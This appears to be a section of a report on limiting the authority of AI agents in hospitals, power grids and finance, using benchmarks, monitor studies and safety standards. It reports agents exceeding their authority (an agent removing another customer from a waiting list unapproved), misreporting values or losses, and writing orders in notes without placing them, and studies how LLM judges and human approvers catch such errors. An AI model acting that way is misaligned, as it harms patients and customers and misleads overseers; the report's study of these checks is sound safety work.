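| Industrial control | Simulation of the action's effects | Errors in the data that the agent and the simulation share | No safety decisions by language models |
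| Finance | Limits on accounts and order sizes | Whether the decision was sound | Human oversight, logs and restrictions on actions |

### Clinical care

Most tests of clinical agents use a copy of a hospital's electronic record system, so no patient is at risk. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks adapted from real cases in which a family doctor had consulted a specialist. The agents had 14 tools for searching records, ordering drugs and tests, and writing notes, and a task took 27 tool calls on average. To complete a task, an agent had to pass all of its checkpoints, about seven per task.

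GPT-5.5, the best of 12 models, completed 46.3% of the tasks in a single run. It completed 28% in all three runs and about 57% in at least one, so its success varied between runs on nearly three tasks in ten. Stronger models have appeared since. A failed task would not necessarily have harmed the patient. In a closer look at two models, the agents rarely reached outright wrong conclusions and more often left out a detail, such as a dose or a follow-up plan. A more worrying failure was writing the correct action in a note without placing the order, because a doctor who reads the note may assume that the treatment has started.

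Faulty tools make such work much less reliable. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made tools return old data or another patient's results, or report a timeout on an order that had gone through. They tested eight fairly small open-weight models, one of them in two modes. When tools were faulty, each model failed in 32–68% of runs on tasks it could complete with working tools. The researchers then placed a program, MedGuard, between the agent and its tools. It checks that results are recent and belong to the right patient, and it looks in the record before repeating an uncertain order. MedGuard raised success on those tasks by 14–47 percentage points.

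However, a higher success rate did not always make the agent safer. In 202 runs that required an action, the number that left a forbidden change in the record fell from 67 to 5 for Gemma-3-12B but rose from 22 to 71 for Phi-4-mini. An agent that gets further with a task may have more chances to change the wrong thing. A hospital should therefore count forbidden changes separately from completed tasks. MedGuard also needs an up-to-date record. When the researchers temporarily hid a completed order from the record, all four models tested with MedGuard failed in all 60 cases.

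A hospital could have another model review each order. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested this by planting one clinical error in each of 416 copies of correct runs. Six open-weight models judged the runs. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged. Given the full run, including the data from the record, a majority of them caught 87% of the errors.

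A program with fixed rules caught 71% of the errors. The rules and the reviewers together caught 97%, because they missed different errors. The rules caught all 38 runs with a skipped blood test, which the benchmark's own grader had accepted. But they missed all 60 orders with the wrong code for a drug, test or referral. The reviewers caught all 60 of those orders but only 35% of the cases where the agent misreported a value.

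Ghafouri's test gives no realistic false-alarm rate to go with the 97%, because all the correct runs it included had already passed the rules. The reviewers' false alarms alone would be a problem, since only 25% of the best reviewer's warnings would be real if one run in 100 contained an error. MedGemma missed four of nine tenfold overdoses despite being tuned for medicine, while the other five reviewers missed none.

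Diagnostic skill is also a poor guide to safety. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) tested 16 models and found that leading models with accurate diagnoses still broke safety constraints in more than half of the high-risk cases. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) proposes limiting supervised agents to preparing orders, messages and referrals, which a clinician reviews independently before they are carried out. Given how often the models broke safety constraints, this limit is sensible for any action that changes a patient's treatment.

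### Industrial control and infrastructure

Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical systems such as pumps, dams and power lines. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate, together with agencies from five other countries, published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. It states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems.

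The guidance says language models will probably work mainly in business networks, on data exported from the control system. It recommends one-way transfers, so that an attacker who takes over the AI system has no route back to the machinery. It also advises operators to decide in advance when to switch back to running without AI, for example when its accuracy falls below a set level. It warns that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before anyone notices. Human approval can't prevent such accidents, so the equipment also needs automatic limits.

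Engineers can calculate many effects of an action on a power grid beforehand, which is an advantage over medicine. Before an agent's action reaches the grid, *TwinGridShield* (2026) uses a simplified model to calculate how power would flow afterwards. The paper contrasts this with a sandbox in which a language model imitates the grid, which can expose risky behaviour but can't establish that an action is safe. The simplified model assumes normal voltages, so it can't detect an action that would push them out of range.

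The agent and the safety check may also rely on the same wrong data. If a faulty sensor reports that an overloaded line is idle, the agent may send more power through it, and the check will pass. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) studies this problem and notes that none of the earlier work it reviews had corrupted the evidence that both the agent and its check relied on. A check is much stronger if it uses separate measurements.

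Physical laws also provide some quick checks. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) gives the example of a test grid that generates 6,297.87 megawatts and delivers 6,254.23, so the losses must be 43.64. Comparing these figures would reveal that an agent had misreported the losses, but not that a simulation had started from the wrong data.

There is little evidence on how often agents would fail in a real control room. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026), which describes work at the French grid operator RTE, points out that most demonstrations use simplified cases, while real studies involve large networks, confidential data and strict procedures. Grid studies like RTE's are a better place to start using agents than live switching, because engineers can repeat a faulty study before anyone acts on it.

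### Finance

Financial agents mostly retrieve data, calculate and write reports, and code can check much of that work. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) gave models research questions and tools for searching company filings. OpenAI's o3, now an old model, answered 51.4% correctly at an average cost of $3.79 per question, while an expert's answer cost $25.66. If an expert redid every wrong answer, the average cost would be about $16. The agent would save money only if finding the wrong answers cost less than about $9 per question.

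*Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) tested an agent on an adviser's office tasks, including work with a customer database. The agent earned about 49% of the available checkpoints. Under an earlier grading method, which gave less credit for correct answers when the agent had trouble reaching a service, it earned about 15%. Logging in and reaching tools remained a major source of failure. The agent was generally more accurate when more detailed instructions left it less to decide.

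Trading is harder to check because profit comes late and depends heavily on luck. If 13 agents with no skill trade independently for five months, each with an even chance of making money in any month, there is a 34% chance that at least one makes money every month. *AStockArena* (2026) therefore examined how agents traded as well as their returns. It collected 3,198 decisions by 13 agents in a simulated Chinese stock market, compared the agents' reports with the changes in their accounts, and checked whether the information available at the time supported their reasons. These checks can expose a false report or an unsupported trade immediately, but they can't show that a well-argued trade was a good one.

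A firm can reverse a trade only at the current market price, so limits on order size and total loss have to apply before the order goes out. FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, lists agents that act without human approval as a risk. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* adds that agents lack tacit knowledge and may be less predictable than ordinary supervision is designed for. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), FINRA's advice to firms includes monitoring what agents can access, defining how people oversee them, logging their actions and restricting what they may do.

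### How safety engineering grades tools

Engineers who build aircraft, cars and industrial machinery have long had to decide how far to trust their compilers and test programs. Their standards classify a tool by the harm an undetected error in it could cause.

| Standard | Field | Lightest grade | Strictest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-330 | Aviation | Tool qualification level 5, typically for a test tool that could miss an error | Level 1, for a tool that produces part of the aircraft's most critical software |
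| ISO 26262 | Cars | Tool confidence level 1, where an error can't affect safety or other steps would very probably catch it | Level 3, where an error could affect safety and other steps would probably miss it |
| IEC 61508 | Industrial systems | Class T1, for a tool that can't affect the running program, such as a text editor | Class T3, for a tool whose output contributes to the running program, such as a compiler |

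A stricter tool qualification grade requires more evidence. DO-330 applies when a tool replaces or reduces work that the aviation software standard requires and nobody verifies the tool's output. Under ISO 26262, a tool's confidence level depends on whether a fault in the tool could introduce or hide a safety error, and how likely other steps are to prevent or catch it. A tool at confidence level 1 needs no further qualification.

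This reasoning applies well to coding agents. If an agent writes software for a car's brakes, its errors could affect safety. ISO 26262 would still put the agent at level 1 if other steps would almost certainly catch those errors, but developers would then mainly have to show that those steps work. Agent-written tests would be weak evidence of this, because the best suites in *TestSuiteBench* missed 45% of the planted faults. A model that replaced a human reviewer would also count as a tool and need its own grade.

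The methods for qualifying a tool fit agents less well. They require a statement of what the tool should do, which is possible for an agent with one narrow job but not for one that accepts any request. They also work best for tools that always give the same output for the same input. DO-178B, the former aviation software standard, allowed only such deterministic tools to qualify. GPT-5.5's varying results in *PhysicianBench* show how far an agent can be from deterministic.

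IEC 61508 requires each new version of a tool to be qualified, although earlier evidence can count if the changes are unlikely to matter. That is hard to show for a new language model because nobody can list what changed in its behaviour. Even a known benefit may not carry over to a new model. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that the specialised design of AMIE, Google's medical system, greatly improved results with Gemini 1.5 Flash, but the advantage almost disappeared with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newer model could already do most of what the design had added.

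These grades also cover only the tools that engineers use to build a system. An agent that operates the brakes or adjusts a chemical process is part of the system and must meet the much stricter requirements for safety software. A language model may still help with the evidence. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) suggests that models could help turn written requirements into monitors that check a running system, but warns against accepting such output at face value.

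### What official guidance asks for

In May 2026, six security agencies from five countries issued general advice on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It advises organisations to rate each action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility, require human approval for high-impact actions, and expand an agent's freedom in stages. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

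The agencies admit that methods for evaluating agents are immature and that this makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". Their caution is reasonable, but their suggestion that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes looks weak. In Ghafouri's experiment, combining six reviewers raised the score for distinguishing faulty and correct runs only from 0.81 to 0.85, because the reviewers mostly made the same mistakes. A fixed rule or a separate source of data would probably help more than another model.

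An ordinary task can include a harmful step. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out its user's request. The user had not approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. Someone rating only the overall task would probably have called it low-risk, so an organisation has to rate the individual actions that the agent's tools allow.

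### A procedure for setting the limits

1. List every action that the agent's credentials permit, including those the job doesn't need, and remove the unnecessary ones. An action with a limit, such as a payment of up to $100, should have its own entry.
2. Rate the worst plausible harm, how many people one mistake could affect, and whether anyone could undo it in time.
3. Name an outside check for each action. Write down what it examines, when it reports, which errors it would miss and whether it relies on the same data as the agent.
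4. Set a tolerable failure rate, based on how often the agent will take the action and how many failures the organisation could accept. Where benefit and harm have a common measure, such as money, the inequality for accepting passing work gives an upper limit.
5. Choose how much authority the agent gets.
   - The agent may act alone if tests have shown that few enough mistakes get past the checks, and someone can stop or undo the rest before they do serious harm.
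   - It may act with approval if a person can compare the proposed action with the evidence first, and tests have shown that people catch enough of the mistakes.
   - It should only advise if no adequate check can report before an irreversible effect. A person then decides from the original evidence, and the agent has no credential for carrying out the action.

Even advice can do harm if people follow it without thinking. CISA and its partners warn that operators may rely on AI too heavily and lose the skills they need when it fails. If nobody can judge the advice independently, the organisation should not use the agent for that decision.

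### How many clean trials are enough

The fifth step depends on showing that failures are rare. If an agent fails at a rate of q and its trials are independent, then

chance of no failures in n trials = (1 − q)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of q at which the chance of seeing no failures in n trials falls to 5%. When n is large, this bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4,700.

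An agent can also miss this target by bad luck. An agent that fails once in 10,000 trials on average is ten times better than required, but it has only a 74% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. Repeating the test until the agent passes would not be a fair solution, because a worse agent would eventually pass too.

Most benchmarks are far too small for this purpose. A perfect score on the 100 tasks in *PhysicianBench* would only show that the failure rate on such tasks was probably below 3%. Zhan and colleagues ran 127,861 evaluations but stress that these were not independent patients. Their main test set came from 88 groups of patients, and its tasks followed ten templates. Rerunning the same cases can show how much an agent's behavior varies, but not how it would handle a kind of patient missing from those cases.

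The trials must also resemble real use, including faulty tools and unclear requests, and the grader must be able to detect failures. If the grader doesn't check for skipped blood tests, three thousand clean results are no evidence that the agent performs the tests. A new model, prompt or tool can change the failure rate, so the old trials may no longer apply.

Testing alone can't provide enough evidence of safety for the most dangerous functions. Even the least demanding safety level in IEC 61508 for a continuously operating function requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Demonstrating that by observation would take about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years on a single machine. Engineers therefore also rely on simple designs, backup systems and limits whose behaviour they can analyse.

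### A worked example

Suppose a clinic wants an agent to handle blood tests that show low potassium. Too little or too much potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm. The clinic might fill in the procedure as follows, with invented numbers.

| Action | Possible harm | Outside check | Tolerable failure rate | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book a repeat blood test | A delayed test, which staff can rebook | Code compares the patient and the test with the doctor's request | 1 in 1,000 | Alone, after 3,000 clean trials |
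| Order a standard dose of potassium | A dangerous heart rhythm, which staff may be unable to reverse | Code checks the patient, the latest result and the total dose; a pharmacist reviews the order | 1 in 100,000 | With approval |
| Change the patient's other medicines | Serious illness, perhaps weeks later | None that reports in time | None that the clinic could demonstrate | Advice only |

The clinic makes 5,000 bookings a year, so a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about five wrong ones. The clinic can test the agent by replaying past requests in a copy of its booking system and comparing the results with the correct bookings. If 3,000 varied cases produce no failure, the agent can start booking on its own. The clinic should still give it a credential that lets it create a booking but not cancel another patient's.

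The clinic orders potassium about 1,000 times a year and would accept at most one dangerous order in a century, or 1 in 100,000 orders. Testing the agent to that standard would take 300,000 trials without a dangerous order, as many orders as the clinic places in 300 years. The clinic therefore has to combine several protections.

First, the agent completes 3,000 varied test cases without a dangerous order, which puts its failure rate below 1 in 1,000. The clinic then tests its pharmacists by slipping 30 dangerous orders into a practice system. If they catch all 30, they probably miss fewer than 10%, by the 3/n rule. Together, these results mean that roughly 1 in 10,000 cases would end with a dangerous order getting past the pharmacists, provided they are no more likely to miss the agent's real mistakes than the planted ones. Approval would reduce the risk much less if the pharmacists were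 as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

The rate is still ten times too high, so coded limits have to stop at least nine in ten of the dangerous orders that the pharmacists would miss. The ordering system can refuse potassium for anyone without a recent low potassium result and cap the total dose per day. The cap has to cover the total because an agent may repeat an order after a timeout, and two safe doses can add up to a dangerous one. In one of Zhan and colleagues' tests, simple retrying produced 51 duplicates in 60 cases with a timeout. If the coded limits don't stop enough dangerous orders, the agent should be limited to giving advice on potassium too.

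Before the agent places any real orders, it can draft them while doctors continue to write their own without seeing the drafts. Comparing the two tests the agent realistically without risk to patients. At 1,000 orders a year, though, collecting 3,000 would take three years, and the clinic would probably have changed the model by then. So most of the trials have to be replayed cases, and the clinic can use the drafts to check whether those cases still resemble its patients. After a dangerous order or a change of model, the agent should go back to drafting until it has passed the tests again.

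### The cost of holding an agent back

People make mistakes too, so an agent can do better than them without being perfect. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* presents MIRA, which took histories, ordered tests and planned treatment for more than 500 real emergency cases in a simulated hospital. The Decoder reports that on 311 of the cases, MIRA reached the right diagnosis 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for four experienced specialists. In the study of AMIE, specialist reviewers rated 95% of its first-visit plans as appropriate, compared with 72% of family doctors' plans.

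Both systems used models that are now old, so a current agent might do even better. A hospital that refuses to use such an agent may therefore be making avoidable diagnostic errors. Critics of the official advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks could fairly object that it is based on the harm an agent might do and leaves out the harm it might prevent.

These results support using agents as advisers more than letting them act alone. Another model played MIRA's patients, and its answers may have been clearer than those of real people in an emergency. The cases came from a public collection that the models may have seen in training. MIRA also recommended substandard care for a small share of patients. EMJ's *EHR-integrated AI agent boosts clinical decisions* reports that MIRA's developers envision it doing routine tasks under supervision or making recommendations for a physician to approve.

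Guardrails can also prevent useful work, which can harm a patient if a needed medical order is never placed. On one set of tasks, Qwen3.5-9B left a forbidden change in the record in 12 runs without MedGuard and in none with it. But successful runs also fell from 481 to 297 out of 732, partly because vague error messages kept the agent from correcting its requests.

The fairest comparison is between the agent and the current way of working, with the same check applied to both. Suppose the clinic's staff get one booking in 200 wrong, or 25 a year, and the agent would get five a year wrong. If the clinic required proof that the agent fails less than once in 10,000 bookings, it would need 30,000 trials without an error. Collecting those from live work would take six years, during which staff would make about 120 more mistakes than the agent would have made.

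However, an average can hide the risk that a faulty update could make the agent repeat the same mistake for every patient, whereas different employees tend to make different mistakes. The clinic can limit the damage by capping the agent's daily bookings and having someone check a few before it starts on the next day's.
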